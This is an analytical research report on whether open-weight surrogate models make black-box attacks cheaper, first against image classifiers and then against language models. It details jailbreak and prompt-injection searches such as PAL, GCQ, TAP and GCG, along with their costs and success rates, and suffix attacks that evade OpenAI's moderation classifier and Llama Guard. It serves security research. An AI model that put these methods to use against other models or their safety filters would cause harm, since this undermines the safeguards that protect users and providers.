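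The surrogate's benefit is smaller still when P-RGF is compared with the best attack that uses no surrogate. On VGG-16 that attack was Bandits, which reuses information from earlier steps. It needed 278 queries on average, against 250 for P-RGF. But Bandits succeeded on only 94.9% of images, and its average excludes the failures, so the true gap is wider than 28 queries.

The experiments also confirm that relying too heavily on the surrogate can make an attack less efficient. When Cheng and colleagues fixed the weight λ at 0.5 and used enlarged patterns, the hybrid needed more queries than the attack without a surrogate on all three targets. On VGG-16, it needed 634 queries, compared with 372 without the surrogate.

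P-RGF helped more against some early defences that compress, randomise or clean up the image before classifying it. Against the randomising defence, the success rate rose from 19.5% without the surrogate to 60.4% with it. This may be because randomness obscures the tiny differences in loss that the query search relies on, but doesn't affect the surrogate's gradient, which the attacker computes locally.

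### Switching direction

Ma and colleagues measured the surrogate's contribution more directly with SWITCH, an attack that follows the surrogate's gradient and reverses direction when the loss doesn't improve. They replaced the gradient with a random vector and left the rest of the attack unchanged. In untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the random version succeeded on 81.8% of images and took 751 queries on average. With eight different surrogates, the attack succeeded on 95.8% to 98.6% of images and took 48 to 147 queries on average. The surrogates therefore reduced the average number of queries by a factor of 5 to 16. The true reduction is slightly larger, because the averages exclude failed attacks and the random version failed more often.

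Ma and colleagues conclude that surrogates whose gradients are closer to the target's save more queries. Their figures support this only loosely. All eight surrogates had cosines of at least 0.108, against 0.026 for the random vector, and all did much better than the random vector. But a surrogate with a cosine of 0.221 needed 116 queries, while one with a cosine of 0.110 needed 98. Average cosine can separate a useful surrogate from a useless one, but it can't reliably rank the useful ones.

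A random direction is also a weak baseline. Ma and colleagues compared SWITCH with Square Attack, a query-only method that changes random squares of the image and keeps any change that lowers the loss. The result depended on how they limited the size of the change. When they limited the total change across the image, SWITCH needed 139 queries on the same CIFAR-10 target and Square Attack needed 866, with similar success rates. When they limited the change to each pixel separately and attacked a larger network, Square Attack succeeded on every image with an average of 332 queries. SWITCH succeeded on 77.2% of images with 522 queries, and the version that falls back on random probes succeeded on 92.8% with 525.

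In some settings, an attacker whose method depends on a surrogate's gradient does worse than one who uses a good random search without a surrogate. This reflects a weakness of SWITCH more than of surrogates, since an attacker with a surrogate can also use Square Attack.

### Searching a space built from surrogates

A surrogate can also change what the attacker searches over. TREMBA, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses surrogates to train a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a change to the image. The attacker then uses queries to adjust the list instead of the pixels. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes this as exploring the generator's latent space, the space of such lists. The surrogate narrows the search before the first query by ruling out many changes that would never fool any classifier.

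In BASES, the attacker makes an image that fools a weighted combination of surrogates, sends it to the target, and uses the target's output to adjust the weights. The search is over one weight per surrogate instead of every pixel value. But it can reach only images that some mixture of the surrogates would produce, so if none of those fools the target, more queries won't help.

Experimenters can't simply remove the surrogates from TREMBA or BASES to measure their contribution. Without them, TREMBA would have to search a different space, which makes it a different attack, and BASES would have nothing to search. Experimenters can replace the surrogates with better or worse ones, as Djilani and colleagues did with BASES. Its success rate against the most robust ImageNet models rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when they gave it robust surrogates.

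### Defended targets

That result is part of a broader argument that black-box attacks look stronger than they are because researchers test them on undefended models. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 attacks against ImageNet classifiers, including some of the best on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. They let each pixel change by at most 4/255 of its range (about 1.6%), compared with 5% in the ImageNet experiments of *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. One of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded on 87.39% of images against an undefended model, but on 2.17% against a model with a 2020 defence.

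Much of the drop in performance comes from a mismatch between surrogate and target, which the attacker can partly fix. In 2019, Suya and colleagues replaced their three ordinary CIFAR-10 surrogates with two adversarially trained ones, and the share of images that transferred directly to the adversarially trained target rose from 10.1% to 40.7%. The hybrid attack's reduction in queries rose from 4% to 21% compared with AutoZOOM alone, and from 1% to 32% compared with NES alone. The researchers suggest that ordinary and adversarially trained models rely on different image features, so a change that fools one kind often doesn't affect the other.

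Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 target, adversarially trained surrogates reduced the number of queries by 36% relative to AutoZOOM, compared with 77% for ordinary surrogates. Suya and colleagues tried all 31 combinations of their five surrogates, and none transferred well to both ordinary and adversarially trained targets. Mixing the two kinds of surrogate didn't help, perhaps because the search concentrates on the ordinary models, which are easier to fool. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained would have to try several sets of surrogates on a few images and keep the best.

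Djilani and colleagues conclude that people who release a robust model may be helping attackers against other robust models, because robust surrogates raised the success rate by an average of 6.49 percentage points across their attacks and targets. Their experiment is close to the right test of how much releasing one more set of weights helps attackers. The extra risk is real, but the success rate was very low to begin with, and even with robust surrogates BASES failed on seven images in eight.

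### Targeted attacks and hard labels

The savings also depend on the attacker's goal. In SWITCH's targeted attacks on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, replacing the random vector with a surrogate cut the average number of queries from 1,537 to between 429 and 891. This is a 1.7- to 3.6-fold reduction, compared with 5- to 16-fold for untargeted attacks. The surrogates' gradients were also less aligned with the target's in the targeted attacks, with cosine similarities between 0.085 and 0.189. Success rates still rose from 50.9% to between 80.1% and 91.8%.

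On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, even that advantage disappeared. RGF, which uses no surrogate, succeeded in 87.6% of targeted attacks on one target, while SWITCH succeeded in 74.7%. SWITCH's successful attacks took about a third as many queries, 1,241 on average against 3,735, so it is the better choice only when the attacker is limited to few queries.

Attacking a target with hard-label access is harder still, and there is much less evidence about it. In the 2023 survey by Suya and colleagues, the best hard-label attack succeeded on 20% of images within 10,000 queries, while attacks that received full scores succeeded almost every time. The survey lists about a dozen attacks that use a pretrained surrogate to save queries or use queries to improve a surrogate, all in the category where the target returns its full scores.

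Brunner and colleagues made at least one earlier attempt to use surrogate gradients with hard labels, in 2018. According to the 2019 *Hybrid Batch Attacks* paper, they found that simply adding the gradients didn't make targeted attacks much more efficient. Prior-OPT, a later hard-label hybrid, has a better way of weighting surrogates, so the survey's account is now somewhat out of date. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* predicts that better starting points should help regardless of the feedback the target gives, which is reasonable, but its experiments all used full scores.

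### Unequal comparisons

Comparisons between attacks can make a surrogate seem more or less useful than it is. An earlier paper introduced ODS-RGF, which uses the gradients of four surrogates, and reported that it beat Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. In the 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues reversed this ranking by giving Square Attack the same four surrogates. They generated candidate adversarial images on the surrogates, tried those on the target first, and ran Square Attack only where they failed.

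| Attack | Surrogates | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | four | 100% | 117 |

The original comparison suggested that surrogates halve the number of queries an attack needs, but a simple design in the same setting used them to cut that number by a factor of 20. Much of this reduction probably comes from candidates that succeed on the first query. This also fits the 2019 experiments, in which the surrogate helped most reliably by providing a better starting point.

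*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 attacks, groups them by the feedback they need. It lists not having to train a substitute model as an advantage of score-based attacks, but that group includes P-RGF and TREMBA, which depend on surrogates, as well as Square Attack, which doesn't. Anyone who compares query counts within the group is therefore comparing attackers with different resources. The survey does warn that many published success rates aren't comparable, and it sets out a framework for checking which ones are.

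Comparisons of transfer attacks can also mislead because researchers usually give each attack the same number of steps on the surrogate. A step takes more computation in some attacks than in others, and running more steps often raises the success rate. The 2023 survey found that one attack's success rate on a target rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for longer than the usual 40 steps, and that some rankings reversed when every attack had 30 minutes per batch of images. A hybrid attack will therefore look weaker than it is if its surrogate stage stops too early.

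Choosing when to stop is difficult because the attacks fooled the surrogates completely almost at once, long before success on the target levelled off. Against one adversarially trained target, success instead peaked after about ten steps, while the loss on the surrogates kept improving. Suya and colleagues also show that the ranking of query attacks can change when the limit is local computing time instead of queries, and they recommend measuring both.

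### What carries over to language models

The result about starting points is the most likely to carry over to language models. It requires only that an input that nearly works on one model is closer to working on another, without relying on gradients or tiny changes to the input. Researchers have since tried the same idea with adversarial suffixes. The gradient results are less likely to carry over because they depend on tiny changes to the input. TREMBA and BASES fall in between, because an attacker could in principle search over short codes or weights and turn the result into text.

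The biggest difference is what the surrogate and the target have in common. In the 2023 survey's classification, every hybrid that relies on a pretrained surrogate assumes that the surrogate's training data came from the same distribution as the target's. The surrogates also sorted images into the same categories as the targets, so an attack aimed at a particular category had the same goal on both models. Suya and colleagues regard the assumption about training data as unrealistic for commercial services, noting, for example, that outsiders don't know GPT-4's training data. They cite earlier work in which attacks did much worse without that overlap, though it concerned transfer attacks and not hybrids.

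Open and closed language models were probably trained on much of the same public text. But a jailbreak's success depends on how each developer trained its model to refuse, and developers usually keep that training private. Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, is an exception.

A closed chatbot also resembles an adversarially trained classifier more than an ordinary one, because its provider has trained it to resist known attacks. If the comparison holds, the rows of the first table with savings of 1% to 17% may be a better guide than those with savings of 70% or 80%. The experiments with robust surrogates suggest that an attacker could recover some of the lost savings by using an open-weight model trained to refuse in a similar way. How much would depend on how similar the two models are. With classifiers, researchers could arrange that similarity by choosing the training data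 themselves.

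## Experiments that remove the surrogate from a language-model attack

In early 2024, two groups of researchers adapted the hybrid attack from image classifiers to language models. Sitawarin and colleagues built PAL, and Hayase and colleagues built GCQ. Both attacks swap tokens in a short string, as GCG does, and use an open-weight surrogate to choose which swaps to try on the target. Both groups also built a version without a surrogate, but only Sitawarin and colleagues ran the two versions on the same model with the same budget and success criterion. Their experiment is therefore the closest to the counterfactual test for a chatbot.

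### How PAL works

PAL splits the steps of GCG between two models. The surrogate, Vicuna-7B in the experiments, performs every step that needs weights, and queries to the target determine which candidate suffix is kept in each round.

1. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and uses the resulting suffix as the starting point.
2. They draw 128 random single swaps in the way GCG does, but with the surrogate's gradient instead of the target's.
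3. They run the surrogate on all 128 candidates and keep the 32 with the lowest loss.
4. They send those 32 to the target and work out the target's loss on each.
5. The candidate with the lowest loss on the target becomes the suffix for the next round, which starts again at step 2.
6. If they wish, they also retrain the surrogate on the target's replies, so that it behaves more like the target on suffixes of this kind.

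Step 4 was the hard part in practice because OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, and the tokens of a phrase of agreement are rarely among them when the model is about to refuse. The attack recovered the missing values with a second query that used another feature of the interface. In March 2024, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues warned on the attack's code page that a change by OpenAI might affect it.

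Even with that method, fully scoring a candidate took two queries per token of the opening phrase, or about 36 for a typical 18-token phrase. At 32 candidates per round, a budget of 25,000 queries would have run out after 21 rounds. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore drop a candidate as soon as the target's most likely next token differs from the phrase, and compare only the candidates that match it for the most tokens. A candidate that fails on the first token takes only a query or two. The rule can discard the candidate with the lowest loss over the whole phrase, but the extra rounds it allowed more than made up for this.

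None of this scoring machinery involves the surrogate, so it can stay in place when the surrogate goes.

### PAL without its surrogate

To make that comparison, Sitawarin and colleagues built RAL (Random-Search Attack on LLMs), which picks its candidates uniformly at random and sends them straight to the target. They tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model that they treated as closed by letting the attack see only what OpenAI's interface would have returned. They tried each attack on 50 requests, with up to 25,000 queries per request. Two of the researchers judged the replies by hand and counted a request as a success if it drew at least one harmful answer.

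The table also includes TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a query-only attack in which one language model writes jailbreak prompts and another grades the target's replies. "Exact phrase" is the share of requests on which the target repeated the opening phrase word for word. The last column, calculated from the published figures, adds the cost of the failed runs, assuming that each used its full budget of $3.60 for PAL, $1.45 for RAL or $5.34 for TAP.

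| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Harmful answer | Exact phrase | Cost of an average successful run | Cost per success, failed runs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 4% | 0% | $3.85 | about $132 |
| RAL, no surrogate | 26% | 10% | $0.60 | $4.73 |
| PAL, no retraining | 48% | 38% | $1.54 | $5.44 |
| PAL, with retraining | 42% | 36% | $1.93 | $6.90 |

The surrogate nearly doubled the success rate, from 26% to 48%. With 50 requests, that is 24 successes against 13, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. The difference is 22 percentage points and its standard error is

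√(0.48 × 0.52 / 50 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 50) = 0.094, or 9.4 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 40 percentage points. The surrogate may have raised the success rate by as little as 7% or more than tripled it. If the two attacks were equally good, a gap this large would occur about one time in 25. Both attacks used the same requests, so a request-by-request comparison would be more precise, but the published figures don't show which requests each attack succeeded on. With retraining, PAL had 21 successes, and the interval for its lead over RAL includes zero.

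The evidence is firmer for the exact phrase the search was trying to produce. PAL without retraining got that phrase 19 times and RAL 5 times, so the surrogate clearly helped the search. It helped less with getting harmful answers, because RAL often got one without the phrase.

A successful run cost $1.54 on average with PAL and $0.60 with RAL, because RAL needs no rented processor to run a surrogate. But these figures leave out failed runs, and RAL failed more often. With failed runs included, the two attacks cost about the same. The small remaining gap is unreliable because Sitawarin and colleagues used the same price per query for PAL with and without retraining, and skipping retraining should be cheaper.

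The surrogate did save queries, but only when failed runs are counted. Judging from RAL's costs, its successful runs took about 10,300 queries on average, close to PAL's 10,700. Including failed runs, PAL used about 38,000 queries per success and RAL about 81,000. Whether the surrogate saves money depends on how much the target charges. At GPT-3.5's prices in January 2024, 25,000 queries cost $1.45, and running the surrogate alongside them cost another $2.15. On these figures, the surrogate would start to pay for itself against a target that charged about 30% more per query than GPT-3.5, and would nearly halve the attacker's bill against one that charged ten times as much.

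### What the ablation leaves open

RAL has no surrogate to supply a starting suffix, a gradient or a filter, so the ablation can't show which of the three produced the gain. In attacks on image classifiers, the surrogate's most reliable benefit was supplying starting points. Starting points may matter here too, because when the surrogate wasn't retrained, its loss tended to rise while the target's fell, which suggests it may filter candidates poorly. Giving RAL the suffix that PAL starts from and leaving the rest of the search random would test this.

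The target was also unusually favourable for this surrogate. Vicuna-7B version 1.5 is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so the surrogate and the target started from the same weights. Attackers will rarely have a surrogate so closely related to a closed model. A surrogate that only shares some training text with the target, or was trained on its replies, resembles it less closely, and Sitawarin and colleagues didn't test how much of the gain would remain with such a surrogate.

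Sitawarin and colleagues never ran RAL on GPT-3.5, so their ablation doesn't cover any closed model. They say they skipped some settings to limit costs, and they estimate that an experiment on 50 requests cost about $75 in API fees.

It is hard to guess what that experiment would have shown. GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613, the June 2023 version, was a much easier target than Llama-2-7B, with the median successful PAL run without retraining taking 1,100 queries instead of 7,700. Random search might have done well on GPT-3.5 too, leaving the surrogate little to add. But Zou and colleagues' suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco transferred to GPT-3.5 very well, so PAL's starting suffix may often have nearly worked before the first query. In that case, the surrogate would have had a bigger advantage than it had on Llama-2-7B.

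### PAL and TAP on GPT-3.5

Without RAL, TAP is the only query-only attack to compare with PAL on GPT-3.5. Vicuna-13B wrote TAP's prompts in this experiment, though a closed model could have done so. The table gives results for PAL without retraining. The last two rows again include failed runs and come from the published figures.

| | TAP on GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | PAL on GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | TAP on GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | PAL on GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 |
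|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 78% | 58% | 70% |
| Queries in an average successful run | 23 | 1,700 | 29 | 3,700 |
| Cost of an average successful run | $1.34 | $0.24 | $1.68 | $0.53 |
| Queries per success, failed runs included | 46 | 8,800 | 96 | 14,400 |
| Cost per success, failed runs included | $2.68 | $1.26 | $5.55 | $2.07 |

On the 0613 version, PAL and TAP had almost the same success rate. PAL's successful runs used more than 70 times as many queries as TAP's but cost less than a fifth as much. So TAP is the better choice for an attacker limited by queries, and PAL for one limited by money.

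The success rates on the 0613 version aren't quite comparable. Sitawarin and colleagues took TAP's figure from the original TAP paper, which labelled only the reply that the grading model rated highest for each request. Sitawarin and colleagues read all of PAL's replies, which gave PAL more chances to succeed. For the 1106 version, released in November 2023, they ran TAP themselves and read all its replies too. PAL did better there, with 35 successes against 29, but 50 requests are too few to separate rates of 70% and 58%. Retraining the surrogate raised PAL's rates to 84% on the 0613 version and 74% on 1106. Each gain was only two or three requests, and the retrained version used more queries.

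PAL's cost advantage over TAP also depends largely on TAP's grading charge. Of the $5.34 for a full TAP run, $4.21 pays for GPT-4 to grade the replies. PAL's estimate excludes grading, which the researchers did by hand. Without the grading charge, an average successful TAP run on the 0613 version would cost about $0.28, close to PAL's $0.24. TAP needs a grader because the grades guide its search, but a cheaper one might work almost as well.

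The best query-only attack to compare against depends on the target. On Llama-2-7B, TAP almost never worked and RAL was the best attack without a surrogate, so PAL's lead over the best query-only attack was the 22 points from the ablation. On GPT-3.5, PAL without retraining was 2 points behind TAP on one version and 12 points ahead on the other, and RAL might have beaten both attacks. These results don't establish that the hybrid outperformed query-only attacks on a closed model.

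### GCQ and exact strings

Hayase and colleagues tried a harder task, making the model output a particular harmful sentence word for word. They reasoned that a model that can make payments or send emails may do damage by producing one exact command. They used 574 target sentences from a collection by Zou and colleagues. AutoDAN, a jailbreak method that evolves human-written prompts and needs no gradients, made Vicuna-7B output at most one of them.

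Unlike GCG, which carries a single suffix forward, GCQ (Greedy Coordinate Query) keeps a buffer of the best candidates so far. In each round, the attacker takes the best candidate, generates many variants with one token changed at random, scores them all on the surrogate and sends the most promising few to the target. Any variant that does better on the target than the worst candidate in the buffer replaces that candidate.

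The buffer also cut the cost by about 30%. The attacker computes a candidate's loss token by token, and the loss can only grow, so they can stop as soon as it passes the loss of the worst candidate in the buffer.

The first results come from open-weight models, with up to about 256,000 evaluations of the target per sentence.

| Attack | Surrogate | Target | Exact sentences produced |
|---|---|---|---|
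| Transfer only | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | 0% |
| GCQ | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | 38.8% |
| GCQ | Vicuna-7B itself | Vicuna-7B | 79.1% |
| Transfer only | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B, Mistral 7B or Gemma 2 2B | 0% |

Replaying a suffix from the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna on the 7-billion-parameter version never produced the exact sentence. Adding queries raised the success rate to 38.8%. This is strong evidence that queries help an attacker who already has a surrogate, and it supports the claim by Hayase and colleagues that defences which only prevent transfer won't be enough. But the comparison can't answer the question about open weights, because it removes the queries and keeps the surrogate.

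In the 79.1% row, the attacker's surrogate is the target itself, so the imperfect surrogate achieved about half the rate of a perfect one. Using no surrogate might even have worked better. On the same kind of task against Vicuna-7B, Hayase and colleagues' surrogate-free variant needed fewer queries than the original GCG did with the target's own gradients. If the original GCG would reach something like 79% in this setting, the surrogate-free attack should reach at least that, about twice the hybrid's rate. This is only weak evidence because the two experiments may differ in their settings, but in theory a badly matched surrogate can discard good candidates.

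### GCQ on GPT-3.5

Hayase and colleagues attacked a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which continues text instead of holding a conversation. They spent at most $1 in API charges per sentence. The surrogate was Mistral 7B, a base model with no refusal training. That makes it unsuitable as the source of a transfer attack, because it has no refusals for a suffix to overcome. It can still work as a filter, which only requires estimating which candidates make a given sentence more likely.

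GCQ got GPT-3.5 to write 79.6% of the 574 sentences word for word at a cost of up to 10 cents each, and 86.0% at up to 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80. The attack did better on short sentences, succeeding on 97.9% of those no longer than the 20-token prompt. Hayase and colleagues retried the 39 longer sentences that had failed, using a prompt twice as long and a $2 limit, and all of them succeeded. GPT-3.5's replies varied between identical calls, and about 90% of the successful prompts worked again in a second test.

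A good part of this success came from the starting prompts, which can be written without an open-weight model. Hayase and colleagues built each one from the wanted sentence itself, because a model that continues text tends to continue a repetition. These prompts produced 161 of the 574 sentences (28%) without any search. When the searches for the first 20 sentences started from random tokens instead, only two succeeded.

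The search then raised the success rate from 28% to 86%, and the surrogate may have been important here. It kept only one candidate in 256, so in principle it could have raised the share of useful queries up to 256-fold, compared with at most fourfold for PAL's filter. The search also had only about 650 evaluations per sentence, and random search has little chance of finding many improvements in so few tries. Still, the starting prompts may have been so good that most improvements were easy to find. Settling the question would have required running GCQ on GPT-3.5 with the same starting prompts and budget but randomly chosen candidates, which Hayase and colleagues did not do.

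### GCQ without a surrogate

They did build a surrogate-free attack, but tested it elsewhere. It samples token replacements at random and uses the target's loss to choose among them. To make up for the lost information, it also changes how candidates are distributed. GCG spreads them over all positions in the suffix, while the surrogate-free variant first tries one replacement in each position, then uses the rest of the round to try replacements at the position where the loss fell most.

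On the exact-sentence task with Vicuna-7B, this change made GCG about twice as efficient when the attacker had the target's gradient. With random replacements and no gradient, the improved attack still beat the original GCG by about 30%. If that 30% is a saving in queries, adding the gradient made the improved attack about 1.4 times as efficient. The change in search strategy, which any attacker can make, gave a larger gain.

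Hayase and colleagues then used the surrogate-free attack on OpenAI's moderation model, a closed classifier that flags harmful text and returns a score for each category of harm. They added a suffix to each harmful sentence and counted an attack as successful if the classifier did not flag the result. About a third of the sentences passed without any suffix. With a separate 20-token suffix for each sentence, 91.4% passed after ten rounds (320 candidate evaluations). They also trained a single suffix on 20 sentences using 2,000 requests, and with that suffix, 99.2% of the other 554 sentences passed.

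The same attack worked on Llama Guard, Meta's open-weight moderation model, though a little more slowly. After 320 evaluations, 87% of sentences passed with a 20-token suffix. Llama Guard does the same job as OpenAI's classifier, so it would have been a natural surrogate, but Hayase and colleagues didn't try that. The attack's success rate on OpenAI's classifier was already near 100%, so a hybrid could hardly have raised it. At most it could have saved some queries, which were free at the time.

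A moderation classifier is an easier target than a chatbot because it returns a score for every input, and the score changes as the attacker edits the suffix. Still, the result shows that a token search can succeed against a closed model without using an open-weight model.

### Removing the gradient from a white-box attack

Researchers can also judge the surrogate with white-box experiments, in which they attack an open-weight model with and without its own gradient. The difference in results is a rough upper limit on how much a surrogate's gradient could help.

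Sitawarin and colleagues tested GCG++, their improved version of GCG, on Llama-2-7B with and without the gradient. After 1,000 steps, GCG++ made the model repeat the opening phrase on 94% of requests with the gradient and on 78% with randomly sampled candidates instead. The original GCG, which uses the gradient, reached 56%. Elsewhere in their results, GCG++ reaches 88% at 1,000 steps, which would shrink the gradient's contribution from 16 points to 10, a gap too small to detect reliably with 50 requests. Adjusting the opening phrase to match how Llama-2 formats its replies helped more than the gradient did, raising the original GCG from 56% to 76%.

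More recent experiments found that the surrogate contributes even less. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) presents RAILS, a search that changes tokens at random and keeps the best result in each batch. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. It compares the usual form of GCG with a version that proposes tokens at random but is otherwise identical.

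| Experiment | Model | What counted as success | Evaluations per run | With gradient | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitawarin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Exact opening phrase | 512,000 | 94% (or 88%) | 78% |
| Nurlanov and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Harmful reply, judged by a classifier | 250,000 | 45% ± 5 | 42% ± 4 |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Agent carries out the hidden instruction | about 205,000 | about 25% | about 33% |

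Hofer and colleagues suggest that the loss is too irregular for a local gradient to be much help. In several of these studies, other improvements mattered more than gradients. Nurlanov and colleagues raised the success rate of the gradient-free attack from 42% to 80% by allowing several attempts and choosing the final prompts from different stages of the search, instead of taking only the one with the lowest loss. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the fixed opening phrase with an objective based on the model's own replies. On Llama 3 8B, random changes selected using that objective beat standard GCG by a large margin.

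These searches all had very large budgets, which favour random proposals because the attacker can test many bad ones. An attacker paying for queries to a closed model can make far fewer of them. The factor of about 1.4 from Hayase and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to that attacker because it measures the queries needed to reach a given success rate. It suggests that gradients save a modest number of queries at smaller budgets too.

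PAL's surrogate, however, made it 2.2 times as efficient as RAL, counting failed attacks. If even the target's own gradient gives a smaller gain than that, much of PAL's advantage probably came from the starting suffix or the filter. Evidence that gradients are weak doesn't show that filters are, because a filter scores each complete candidate.

An attack that doesn't use gradients can still depend on open-weight models. The attack by Nurlanov and colleagues needs log-probabilities, and they ran its 250,000 evaluations on open-weight models, which have no per-query fees or abuse monitoring. To attack closed models, they searched on several open ones at once and tried up to 20 of the resulting prompts per request. With Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen as sources, the prompts worked on 82.9% of requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 12.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama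 3 raised the GPT-4 Turbo rate to 22.0% but lowered the other two.

Searching without gradients made it easier to use several models at once. Models split text into tokens differently, so a gradient over one model's tokens is hard to combine with a gradient over another's. A random search can propose a change to the text and then score it on each model separately. Open weights can therefore help even an attacker who doesn't use gradients, because the attacker can run the search on open models for free.

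### Closed models since GPT-3.5

A search of preprints found no 2025 or 2026 study that removes the open-weight surrogate from a hybrid attack on a current closed model, the way the February 2024 comparison of PAL and RAL did for an earlier one. Several newer experiments come close.

Hofer and colleagues tested two of the three routes to a closed model on GPT-5. They replayed GCG injections optimised on small open-weight models, which worked less than 1% of the time. They also ran TAP directly against GPT-5, with GPT-5 itself writing the injections, so this attack needed no open-weight model. It succeeded in 4.5% of trials, and at least one of four separate runs succeeded on about 14% of the test cases. When TAP looked for a single injection to use across many tasks, its average success rate was nearly the same, but it broke about 30% of the cases. Hofer and colleagues didn't test a hybrid,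 so we can't tell from their results whether adding some queries would have made the ineffective transfer attack useful, as it did on Vicuna.

TAP also did better than the white-box attack GCG on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, succeeding in 44.6% of trials compared with GCG's 23.0%. On Llama-2-7B, GCG did better, and TAP succeeded in only 4%. The two experiments differ in the goal as well as the model. An agent is supposed to follow instructions, so a persuasive instruction may be all the attacker needs, while Llama-2-7B was trained to refuse harmful requests. In a setting like Qwen3-4B's, an ablation of a token-swapping hybrid would be a poor measure of the value of open weights, because the attacker's real alternative is TAP.

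*Fun-tuning* (2025) includes an ablation on a closed model, Google's Gemini. The attacker submits data to Gemini's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train their own version of the model, and uses the returned training loss to guide a search for prompt injections. Removing the influence of the fine-tuning, with everything else unchanged, made the attack worse by more than the variation between runs. A good signal therefore helps a search on a closed model. But this signal comes from the target itself, so the ablation does not measure what an open-weight model could contribute.

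Another approach reduces the need for a surrogate by getting a better signal from the target's ordinary replies. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) prompt the target to express its confidence in words and use the answers to guide the search. Their attacks need neither log-probabilities nor another model's scores. They find that larger and better models express their confidence more accurately, which would make such attacks more effective as models improve. If that holds, query-only attacks now have a stronger baseline than the one RAL provided in 2024, and a new ablation on a closed model would need to use this stronger method in the version without a surrogate.

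## Measurements of how closely an open model tracks its target

The ablations don't show how useful an ordinary open-weight model would be against a closed one. A surrogate saves queries only if candidates that do well on it also tend to do well on the target, so researchers can get some evidence by measuring how well success or loss on one model predicts success or loss on another. Most of these measurements come from pairs of open models. Most also compare finished attacks, whereas a hybrid has to rank small changes to an unfinished one.

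### The two losses during a search

PAL computes the loss of every shortlisted suffix on both models, so Sitawarin and colleagues could compare the two. They plotted both losses for the suffix kept in each round, averaged over 50 requests, with Vicuna-7B as the surrogate and a Llama 2 chat model as the target. (The plot is labelled 13B, although their success rates are for the 7B version.) Without retraining, the surrogate's loss rose or levelled off as the target's fell. When the surrogate was retrained on the target's replies, the two losses fell together.

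The negative correlation is puzzling because a filter that prefers suffixes with a low surrogate loss should then keep the wrong ones, yet PAL did better than RAL, the version with no surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the two losses agree on randomly drawn suffixes and disagree only on the suffix that does best on the target in each round.

This is plausible, and PAL's starting point is another reason to expect it. The search begins from a suffix already optimised on the surrogate, so the surrogate's loss starts low, and almost any route towards a suffix that suits the target will raise it. The loss can therefore rise over hundreds of rounds even if the surrogate identifies the better swaps within each round.

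But PAL's lead over RAL is weak evidence that the losses agree, since the lead may come from the starting suffix, which RAL also lacks. A direct test would draw random swaps at several points in the search, score them on both models and compare the rankings. The level of agreement matters a great deal for a filter like PAL's, which keeps a quarter of the candidates. Suppose the two losses follow a joint normal distribution over random swaps. With a correlation of 0.3, the filter would keep about 55% of the target's best 1% of swaps, so these would be about 2.2 times as common in the shortlist as in the full pool. With a correlation of −0.3, it would keep only about 6% of them, and a random shortlist of the same size would contain about four times as many.

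Sitawarin and colleagues also compared whole runs with different settings, such as batch size, on Llama-2-7B. Without retraining, the target's loss ended lowest in runs where the surrogate's loss ended at about 0.75. The target's loss was higher when the surrogate's ended below that, which they interpret as overfitting to the surrogate, and slightly higher when the surrogate's ended above it, which they call underfitting. The overfitting result agrees with what Zou and colleagues saw when they replayed suffixes on closed models, where success rose and then fell as the search went on.

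Sitawarin and colleagues believe that PAL generally works better with retraining because the open model tracks the target better. Their success rates only partly support this. Retraining slightly raised the share of harmful answers on both versions of GPT-3.5 but lowered it on Llama-2-7B. The loss measures how likely the target is to produce the exact opening phrase, and retraining lowered the share of answers with that phrase from 28% to 18% and from 16% to 12% on the two versions of GPT-3.5, and by two points on Llama-2-7B. Each change amounts to five or fewer of 50 requests, so none is reliable alone, but they give no sign that better tracking improved the search.

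One reason may be that the two losses can fall together without the surrogate becoming a better guide. The attack retrains the surrogate on the latest suffixes and the target's replies to them. As the replies get closer to the wanted phrase, the surrogate learns to give that phrase after those suffixes, which lowers its loss. But to be useful as a filter, the surrogate has to predict the target's response to suffixes that neither model has seen.

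### Three sizes of the same model

Hayase and colleagues measured the surrogate's usefulness more directly. They ran GCG with queries to the target but took the gradient from a different model, aiming to make the target output exact harmful sentences. The models were the 7B, 13B and 33B versions of Vicuna 1.3. Against the 33B model, the 13B model's gradient worked almost as well as the 33B model's own. The 7B model's gradient worked poorly against both larger models, and the 13B model's gradient worked poorly against the 7B model.

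The search was allowed nearly 400 times as many queries as the later search on GPT-3.5. A search that long should make up for some bad guidance from the surrogate, so a surrogate that does poorly here would probably do worse under a realistic query limit.

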